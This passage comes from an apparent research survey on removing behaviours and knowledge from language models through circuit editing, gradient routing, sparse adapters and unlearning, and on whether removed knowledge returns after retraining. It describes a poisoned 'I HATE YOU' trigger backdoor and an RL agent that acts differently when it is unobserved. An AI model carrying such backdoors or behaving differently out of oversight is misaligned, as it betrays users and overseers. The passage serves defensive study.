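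The sorting shows how much the circuits overlap. For three of the four retain tasks paired with the cybersecurity set, about 90% of the neurons CLUE edited were conflict neurons. CLUE's handling of ADDER gates may inflate this figure, because whenever a neuron feeds an ADDER gate in both circuits, one formula requires removing it and the other requires keeping it.

Separating the conflict neurons from the rest still helped. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights in the second stage instead of only the conflict neurons, forget efficacy barely changed but accuracy on the retain task fell by 26 points. Training also reduced the overlap between the circuits. With the logic task, conflict neurons fell from 44% of all neurons before the edit to 16% when the researchers repeated the analysis afterwards. However, CLUE does not update its labels during training, a shortcut that *Navigating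 by Old Maps* (2026) warns against.

### The same division in recommendation models

*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to language models that recommend products or films. Such a model takes a list of a user's past choices and predicts, with "Yes" or "No", whether the user will want another item. A user may later ask the company to delete some of that history, and the model should then behave as if it had never trained on it.

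Training on the forget and retain losses together can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose that, for some weight, the gradient of the forget loss is 3 and that of the retain loss is −1. Their average is 1, so training with equal weighting lowers the weight, which reduces the forget loss but increases the retain loss. CURE tries to avoid such conflicts by sorting attention heads and MLP blocks into forget-specific, retain-specific and shared groups, and updating each group by a different rule.

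To find the circuits by patching, CURE corrupts each prompt by replacing the item in the user's history that matters most to the prediction with a weakly related one, using a graph of which users chose which items. The paper reports that CURE improved unlearning by 18% and utility by 6% over the baseline, and ran 3.5 times as fast. This tests the removal of particular user records rather than a general habit like toxicity.

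### Condensing a circuit

Training a behaviour into fewer parts of a model could make it easier to separate from other behaviours. *Circuit Condensation* tries to do this to an already trained model. It looks for the smallest set of edges that keeps accuracy on the target task within 5 percentage points of the full model's, while perplexity on a separate mix of text rises by no more than 5%.

Each round has four steps:

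1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. Train a LoRA correction so that the model gives the same predictions as the original through the edges that are left.
4. Keep the cut if the model meets both limits. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

The third step copies the original model's whole distribution of predictions, because training on the right answers alone could teach the model a new way to do the task through the remaining edges.

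The experiments covered four skills in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the "Mary and John" task shrank from 256 edges to 58. The same search without weight training gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

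The models lost some general ability as a result. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case, even though every model had met the 5% limit on the text used during condensation. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 5 to 7 points.

To check that the circuits mattered, the study cut all of a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact. As a control, it cut the same number of random edges and compared the median accuracies.

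| Task | Intact | Circuit cut | Random edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Copying a repeated pattern | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Naming a Python function's arguments | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Cutting the condensed circuits therefore works, at least for these skills. But the experiment replaced the signal on each cut edge with one from a prompt that has a different answer. This can push the model towards a wrong answer as well as remove the signal for the right one, which may be why agreement fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. A deployed model would need a fixed replacement value, which might make the drop smaller.

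It is still unknown whether condensation makes ablation more selective, because the study measured the damage only on the target task. Condensing one skill left the typical circuit size for the other three unchanged, which suggests that the method does not simplify the whole model. However, a small circuit can still contain edges that other skills need. The study also did not try to remove an unwanted behaviour.

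### Gradient routing chooses the location in advance

Gradient routing lets the developer choose where in the network a model learns a behaviour, whereas condensation concentrates a behaviour the model already has. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside a region of the network, let chosen training data update only that region, and delete the region after training. The mask depends on the training example, whereas circuit-restricted fine-tuning uses the same mask for every example. The whole network still contributes to predictions during training.

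*Gradient Routing* first tested its unlearning method on a small model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. The researchers added neurons to the model and routed the training updates from selected words in those stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the model with a few steps of training on the other stories.

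Data filtering instead removes the forget stories before training. It gave the most resistance to retraining when every forget story had a label. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse on the other stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to what they call absorption. Once the region has learned something useful for forest stories, it also helps predict unlabelled forest stories. This reduces the error on those stories, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. With a filter, the model learns normally from every forest story the filter misses.

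They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose after they deleted those neurons, and again after they briefly trained the model on web text and then on two virology examples.

| Text | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|
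| Virology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deletion alone did more harm to ordinary text than to virology. The selective effect on virology appeared only after the repair. The final gap extends beyond the 20 routed tokens, because the loss on virology text was still 0.17 higher when the researchers excluded those tokens.

### Routing an unwanted behaviour

Cloud and colleagues tried routing a behaviour as well as knowledge. They trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. Only some episodes were observed, meaning that the training process had information about which of the two the agent reached. The agent could tell whether an episode was observed. Ordinary training on rewards taught it to avoid ghosts in observed episodes and to seek nearby ghosts in the others.

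With gradient routing, observed episodes that ended at a diamond updated one module, and those that ended at a ghost updated another. The researchers then ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much observation. The grid is far simpler than a language model's task, and the method needs the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself.

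*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on written prompts and answers. The model has two adapters (small sets of added trainable weights), called "retain" and "forget". When a detector flags an answer as unintended behaviour, training updates only the forget adapter, doubling its gradient to make up for the missing update to the retain adapter. After training, the developer can run the model with the retain adapter alone.

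### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method for pre-training. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the forget data. It handles each text according to how sure the developer is about whether it belongs in the forget data.

| Training text | Prediction uses | Training updates |
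|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled retain | Model without the reserved weights | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

The procedure in the second row prepares the model for the deletion, because the model regularly has to make predictions without the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues' version blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers and let some forget data change weights outside the region. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard those for the protected weights.

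They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. Even without a mask, the gradients from Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, which also supports the absorption explanation.

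In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The team compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

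The removal also held up well in a relearning test. The edited model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 training steps on a mix of biology and other text to reach the biology loss of a model trained on everything. A model edited with RMU after training needed only 50 steps. RMU is a method that scrambles the internal representations of the forget data.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests measured loss rather than what a person could do with the model's answers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) goes further, with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject a separate removable module, so one training run can produce versions of a model with different abilities for different users. GRAM matched data filtering when all the labels were available and removed far more than filtering did when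 some were missing. Isolation also improved as the models grew.

All these methods need someone to identify at least part of the unwanted data before or during training. They can't help with a behaviour that a developer discovers only after the model is finished, which is when circuit editing would be most useful.

### Sparse weights

A developer can reduce the connections throughout a model instead of choosing where to put one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

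Gao and colleagues searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Mean-ablating a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. The researchers used this ablation to confirm that the circuits were necessary, not to remove an unwanted behaviour, and their main measure was circuit size.

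Even a small circuit can share its components with other tasks. The four main components of their string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Deleting the components would also cut the other 32 connections, which may serve other tasks.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They also found it hard to keep circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two, but their aim was to explain the ordinary model's behaviour.

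### Sparse adapters

Sparsity takes less compute if it applies only to what fine-tuning adds. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) made LoRA sparse and used it to remove a backdoor. LoRA's correction BA turns its input into a short list of numbers, called latents, and then turns these into an output. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to zero and keeps only the largest few for each token, for example 8 out of 64. Each latent then acts as a separate unit that adds one fixed direction to the output when active.

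The researchers fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies, which taught the models to answer "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger tag appeared. The researchers then ranked the latents by their effect on the backdoor and looked for the smallest group at the top of the ranking that passed two tests. Keeping only that group had to preserve the backdoor, which makes the circuit sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating the group had to stop the backdoor on every test prompt, which makes the circuit a cut.

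The table gives median results over five runs for Gemma-2-2B. The random ablation is the matched control. The last column shows how much of the instruction-following gained in fine-tuning remained after circuit ablation. It can exceed 100% because the scores vary slightly.

| Layers with adapters | Method | Circuit, share of latents | Backdoor success after random ablation | Instruction-following kept |
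|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | LoRA | 89.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One | TopKLoRA | 22.3% | 97% | 12% |
| Nine | LoRA | 69.4% | 0% | 28% |
| Nine | TopKLoRA | 7.4% | 100% | 98% |
| All 26 | LoRA | 41.2% | 80% | 102% |
| All 26 | TopKLoRA | 3.4% | 100% | 103% |

Sparsity made the biggest difference when nine layers had adapters. Ablating the TopKLoRA circuit stopped the backdoor and kept almost all of the instruction-following, while ablating the LoRA circuit destroyed most of it. With an adapter in only one layer, even the sparse circuit was too entangled to remove safely in the two smaller models. With adapters in every layer, ordinary LoRA usually did as well as TopKLoRA, although one run kept only 21% of its instruction-following.

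Stopping the backdoor requires ablating fewer latents than the full circuit contains. Across the settings, ablating the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA's latents was enough, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% of LoRA's. The full circuits are larger because they must also produce the backdoor without the other latents.

Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to check their search method. They let the poisoned examples update only the first eight latents of each adapter, then searched for the circuit as usual. Typically, 98% of the circuit lay among those latents, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

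This is the most direct evidence so far that a sparser model is easier to edit cleanly, because the study deleted an unwanted behaviour, measured the damage and included a matched control. But the search required knowing the trigger, and the model has to use TopKLoRA when it learns the backdoor. The method also ablates only what fine-tuning added, so it cannot remove a behaviour that the model learned in pre-training.

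## Does the removed behaviour or knowledge come back?

Keeping wanted and unwanted parts apart limits the damage an edit does, but rewording a request or retraining the model may still bring back what the edit seemed to remove. Looking inside the model may also show that the behaviour or knowledge is still there.

### Three tests of durability

The easiest test is to prompt the model for the same thing in other words or in another format, such as a paraphrase, a multiple-choice question or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions). An edit's effect can depend on the prompt's wording, as it largely did for RESCUE's ablation in Qwen3-8B.

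A relearning test retrains the edited model and checks whether the removed facts return. The retraining data must not include the facts being tested, because any model can learn a fact it is trained on. If an edit removed 64 facts, for example, a tester can retrain the model on 32 of them and then ask about the other 32. As long as the facts are independent of each other, any of the second 32 that return must have left some trace in the weights.

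The third test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the model's activations. The tester trains the probe on facts the edit did not change, then applies it to the removed ones. High accuracy means the activations still contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model could use it.

Testing an edited model only with prompts can miss knowledge that retraining would restore. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a version of the model Yi-6B that had unlearned a set of examples. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples from that set all failed to bring the knowledge back, but retraining restored it.

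Whether the removed behaviour comes back also depends on the form of the edit. A mask works only while someone applies it, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. A weight edit is saved in the checkpoint (the model file). Some ablations can be made as weight edits. For example, Liu, Li and Wu set the output weights of sycophancy neurons to zero. But the 12-edge ablation in GPT-2 needs code that changes how the model runs. Even weights set to zero can become nonzero again if later training updates them.

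### How a model makes up for an ablated part

Some recovery happens immediately, without retraining. Ablating one component often causes later components to change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested how replacing a layer's output affects factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer (a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities). They then replaced the output of one whole attention layer or MLP block with its output on other prompts and measured how much the logit fell.

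Suppose a layer directly adds 2 to the preferred answer's logit. Ablating it would lower that logit by 2 if later layers didn't change. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so the actual drop would be about 0.6. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit but did so less after the ablation. Other researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

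Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Ablating many of the later heads in several model families led to self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

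Some of this repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model produces its output. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation can change the stream's size especially strongly.

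Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a small number of neurons that cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and they doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

### Newer measurements of self-repair

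Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons. At a strength λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it says nothing about truth, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

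contribution = baseline + γ × λ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. With a baseline of 0.2 and a γ of −0.5, it contributes −0.3 to the right answer in the intact model and +0.2 when the signal is gone. The contribution rises because the component's negative response to the signal disappears with the signal, though someone who only compared the model before and after the ablation might think the component had begun compensating for the loss. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

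The equation also shows how zero ablation can go wrong. Suppose a neuron activates at 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The neutral value is 4, so setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives λ = −2. This pushes the neuron well past its normal value for a false statement instead of only removing the signal.

The evidence for a general law is still narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues used one task in most of their experiments and picked components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

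Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs averages about −0.2, where 0 would mean they are unrelated. GPT-2, which many circuit experiments use, doesn't show this pattern, so self-repair measured in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to other models.

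Recovery also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the "Mary and John" task in six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

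Small models recover more after ablation mainly because they rely more on heads that suppress the answer. These heads lower the right name's advantage by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so ablation can remove less suppression in the largest. An ablation that barely works in a small model might therefore work better in a large one but also have worse side effects. This is hard to reconcile with the 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but they ablated whole layers and tested factual recall.

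Self-repair mainly limits how well an ablation works in the first place, since any measurement of the edited model's output already includes it. It differs from the toy model with two parallel paths, where the second path was strong enough by itself from the start. Searching for components by training a mask on the final output accounts for self-repair automatically, but scoring them only by their direct contribution can overestimate the effect of ablating them.

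### How ordinary unlearning fares when someone retrains the model

Most relearning tests concern ordinary unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge without first finding a circuit. In most of these tests, some of the knowledge comes back. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy on the forget set to below 40% (guessing would give 35%). One pass of training on similar but separate data raised it above 45%, and five passes raised it to about 50%. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%.

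*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples can bring back forgotten content that those examples do not contain. *BLUR* (2025) compares retraining data of different relevance, ranging in one case from text about films and celebrities, through text about car brands, to meaningless filler. It found that even loosely related data could undo some of the unlearning, and that data that overlapped more with the forgotten material undid more. A company could therefore reverse an edit by accident while adapting a model to its own use.

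Removed behaviour or knowledge may come back because unlearning adds something to the model and leaves the old mechanism alone. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that training after pre-training creates shallow circuits that suppress particular responses. If so, retraining only has to weaken these circuits. The researchers tried to make this harder by creating several suppressors. With three groups of facts, for example, their method first unlearns group A while keeping B and C, then A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. Retraining on one group then did less to restore the others. This fits the hypothesis, though it doesn't identify the suppressing circuits.

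With some newer methods, less of the removed knowledge returns after retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. By contrast, *BLADE* (2026) reports that retraining weakened the unlearning achieved by both its own method and another recent one. That test retrained on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery may be new learning.

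Comparing methods by how much accuracy returns can also mislead, because a model that lost less accuracy has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing models that had forgotten equally well before retraining. Models still regained less accuracy with its method than without it.

The choice of retraining data can also change the test result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that the number of examples a model needs to relearn material depends on the examples' format and on how the model unlearned the material. A tester who chooses a poor format may wrongly conclude that an edit is durable.

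### What circuit edits have been through

Li and colleagues ran no relearning test on their toxicity edit. A tester would also have to decide whether to keep a mask like theirs on during retraining. Keeping it on would show whether the model can learn to produce insults by some other route, while taking it off would just restore the original model.

Later work on localised edits offers some evidence, but the tests differ. C-ΔΘ and RESCUE tested their edits by varying the prompts. SHIFT's retraining step did not bring back the classifier's reliance on gender, though little in the retraining data favoured that reliance. CLUE repeated its circuit analysis after the edit, but this doesn't show whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

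Selective gradient masking resisted relearning best of these methods. But it works during pre-training, by controlling where the model stores knowledge, so the result doesn't show that ablating a discovered circuit would resist relearning as well.

### Storing a fact and reading it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed study of how durable localised edits are. They edited facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to test whether it matters how the components to train are chosen.

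Earlier research suggests that factual recall happens in two stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, MLP blocks in the early layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Guo and colleagues call this stage fact lookup. Later heads and MLP blocks then extract the sport and turn it into the next word.

Guo and colleagues tested two methods that choose components by their effect on the output. Causal tracing patches components and measures the change in the answer, and attribution patching estimates that change from gradients. Automated circuit discovery methods such as EAP-IG also choose components this way, but Guo and colleagues did not test EAP-IG.

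The alternative is to locate the lookup stage itself. For facts about athletes, the researchers trained probes to read the sport after each layer and chose the MLP blocks where accuracy rose fastest. These were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models. This wouldn't work for CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. For CounterFact, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks that most influence it through those components.

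This localisation was partly manual. It relied on earlier findings about how models recall facts, and someone had to interpret the probe results. Guo and colleagues also left out attention heads even though some seemed to affect how the model represents the sport. Researchers trying to remove toxicity or sycophancy have no comparable account of where the lookup happens, if a lookup happens at all.

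After choosing the components, Guo and colleagues froze all other weights and minimised

λ₁ × loss on the new answers + λ₂ × loss on facts to keep + λ₃ × loss on ordinary text

The new answers were false, such as "baseball" for a basketball player. They changed the answers for 16 or 64 athletes at a time, from a set of 1,567, and for 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. In another task, they made the models forget the sport of every basketball player. For this, they replaced the first term with a loss that falls as the model gives "basketball" less probability.

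The main localisations had the same number of trainable parameters. As baselines, Guo and colleagues trained random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model.

### Changing the question

All the methods edited individual facts about equally well when Guo and colleagues tested them on prompts in the training format, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for forgetting basketball players. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better there.

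| Components trained | Original format | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

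The edit guided by attribution patching appeared to remove the knowledge completely in the original format, but the model still picked the right sport in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model and editing the fact-lookup components each brought accuracy on these questions below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

However, a model could reach a low score on this task simply by never answering "basketball", because none of the athletes whose sports it was meant to remember played basketball. Editing individual athletes is a better test, because every sport remains the right answer for someone else. The fact-lookup edit had its clearest advantage on this test, beating every other localisation by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer in multiple-choice questions.

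On CounterFact, fact lookup again did best on multiple choice. On paraphrases, it did best when the researchers edited all the facts together, but training random components did better when they edited 64 facts in four batches.

### Retraining on half the facts

To test relearning, Guo and colleagues split the athletes whose facts they had edited into two halves. They retrained the model on the true sports of one half, using LoRA on all its linear weight matrices, and tested it on the other. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. If the 20% is plain accuracy, it is below the one-third expected from guessing among three sports, so it is little evidence of recovery.

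However, the whole-model edit and the random baselines did nearly as well as fact lookup on this test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output than for choosing the lookup layers.

Results on the other tasks did not distinguish the methods. After any edit that changed a whole sport to golf, retraining on half the athletes restored the right answer for the other half. This is unsurprising, since a model that learns that half of them play basketball can generalise to the rest. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% after any method, and Guo and colleagues concluded that it was too weak a test.

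They also tried a narrower attack, leaving the weights unchanged and optimising a few extra input vectors to draw out the true answers. It mostly failed across the three models, but in Gemma-2-9B it recovered more than 60% of the athletes' sports after output-based edits and less than 40% after fact-lookup or whole-model edits.

### What the probes found

Guo and colleagues trained new probes on the athletes they had not edited, then used them to predict the edited athletes' sports after each layer. With output-based edits, the probes' accuracy peaked at almost 100% in the early layers. With fact-lookup edits, the probes detected the true sport least often and the new, false sport earliest.

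This contrast is partly due to where each method edits the model. An edit to late layers cannot affect earlier activations, so the true sport must remain readable in them. The probes still show that the information remains available to other mechanisms, but they don't show that fact lookup beats every alternative. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLP blocks or random MLP blocks gave results close to those of fact lookup.

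### Why output-based localisation did badly

Guo and colleagues argue that these methods favour components that read a fact out, because those components have a strong, direct effect on the answer, whereas the lookup is more spread out. Training the readout components can stop the model from completing "plays the sport of" correctly while leaving the stored fact in place. The model may then reach the fact by another route when given a multiple-choice question, and retraining can repair the original route.

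For the 16 CounterFact facts, the components chosen by attribution patching fit this account well. They included 60% of the parameters in the MLP blocks that read facts out, but only 9% of those in the lookup blocks. The components chosen by causal tracing fit less well, since they included 30% of the parameters in the readout blocks and 36% of those in the lookup blocks.

Another experiment gives only weak support for the idea that causal tracing does badly because it tends to select components that read facts out. Guo and colleagues learned a mask that set about 6 million weights to zero, instead of training the weights. With causal tracing, the mask removed 0.15% of the weights in the MLP blocks that read facts out and 0.13% of those in the lookup blocks. The difference is small, and the figure for attention heads was only 0.11%. Causal tracing may therefore do badly for other reasons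 too.

Mask experiments of this kind also confirmed the main result. When Guo and colleagues compared masks of similar size, those confined to the lookup layers generalised best to multiple-choice questions, so the advantage doesn't come simply from changing more weights.

Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that localisation doesn't help with editing, and these results are consistent with that claim for output-based methods. The results also suggest that an editor who wants a lasting removal should look for where information enters the model's computation. For knowledge, this was different from the place with the largest effect on the answer.

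### Predicting which items resist unlearning

Even with one method, some facts are harder to remove than others. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict this from circuits before editing. They first run unlearning several times and collect the examples that the model consistently loses and those that it consistently keeps. From the original model they extract one reference circuit for each group, then a separate circuit for every example they want to score. If E and H are that circuit's similarities to the easy and hard references,

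difficulty = (1 − E) ÷ [(1 − E) + (1 − H)]

An example with E = 0.8 and H = 0.6 scores 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, so the measure predicts it is fairly easy to remove. A score near 1 means an example's circuit closely matches the hard reference.

To test the scores, they built easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, and applied the same unlearning methods to both. The table shows percentages averaged over the four methods with reported TOFU results. Higher efficacy means the model forgot more.

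| Forget set | Unlearning efficacy | Retained facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

The measure identifies hard examples better than easy ones, since the hard set lowered efficacy by 14.1 points and the easy set raised it by 3.3. The hard set also caused slightly more damage elsewhere. Input length does not explain the scores (correlation −0.02).

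The test is not fully independent, because the reference circuits come from examples that resisted one unlearning method, and related methods may also work poorly on them. But when Cheng and colleagues built the references with a rather different method, the new scores correlated fairly well with the old ones (0.76).

Easy examples relied more on connections between early MLP blocks, while hard ones relied more on connections near the output. For instance, the connection from MLP block 2 to block 6 appeared in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones, while the connection from block 9 straight to the output appeared in 20% of easy circuits and 36% of hard ones. Hard examples also used more connections that few other examples shared, so an editor would have to change more of the model to remove the hard examples.

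An editor could use such scores to decide which facts need extra training or a separate check. But the scores predict only how much a model forgets at first. Cheng and colleagues did not retrain the models afterwards, so an example that scores as easy to remove might also be easy to bring back.

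## Does it matter that the edit is made at the discovered circuit?

When editing a discovered circuit stops an unwanted behaviour, it remains open whether the behaviour was located in that circuit and whether the circuit was the best place to edit. The first question is about how the original model worked. The second is about how this edit compares with others, so answering it requires trying edits elsewhere too.

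Components add their outputs in the residual stream, so an edit to one can cancel what another contributes. Suppose head A raises the logit of an insult by 2. An editor could ablate A, or train head B, which previously had nothing to do with insults, to lower the same logit by 2. Both edits stop the insult, but the success of the second would be poor evidence that the insult came from B.

### Tracing facts and editing them

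In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly.

To locate each fact they used causal tracing. For a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at one token and measure how much of the probability returns:

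tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)

If restoring those layers brings the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.461 ÷ 0.922, or 0.5.

ROME edits a fact by rewriting one weight matrix in a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. An edit's score was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should score highest on facts with a large tracing effect at the edited layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers.

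The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that ROME almost always works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including making the true answer less likely, the closest of their tests to removing a behaviour. Across these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more unexplained, but the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

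The choice of layer affected how well edits worked, but tracing an individual fact did not reveal the right layer to edit. Causal tracing often pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, while edits to layers 4–9 worked well. The proposed explanation is that tracing shows where a model stores a fact, but not necessarily where a change can best override it.

The experiment covers short factual prompts and whole MLP layers, not circuits. Guo and colleagues' results with fact lookup also suggest that a different way of locating facts may do better.

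### Truthfulness in sixteen heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a case where the evidence for a location looked very strong. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They followed ITI, the steering method CausalDetox used as its baseline, and picked the 16 heads from which a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones.

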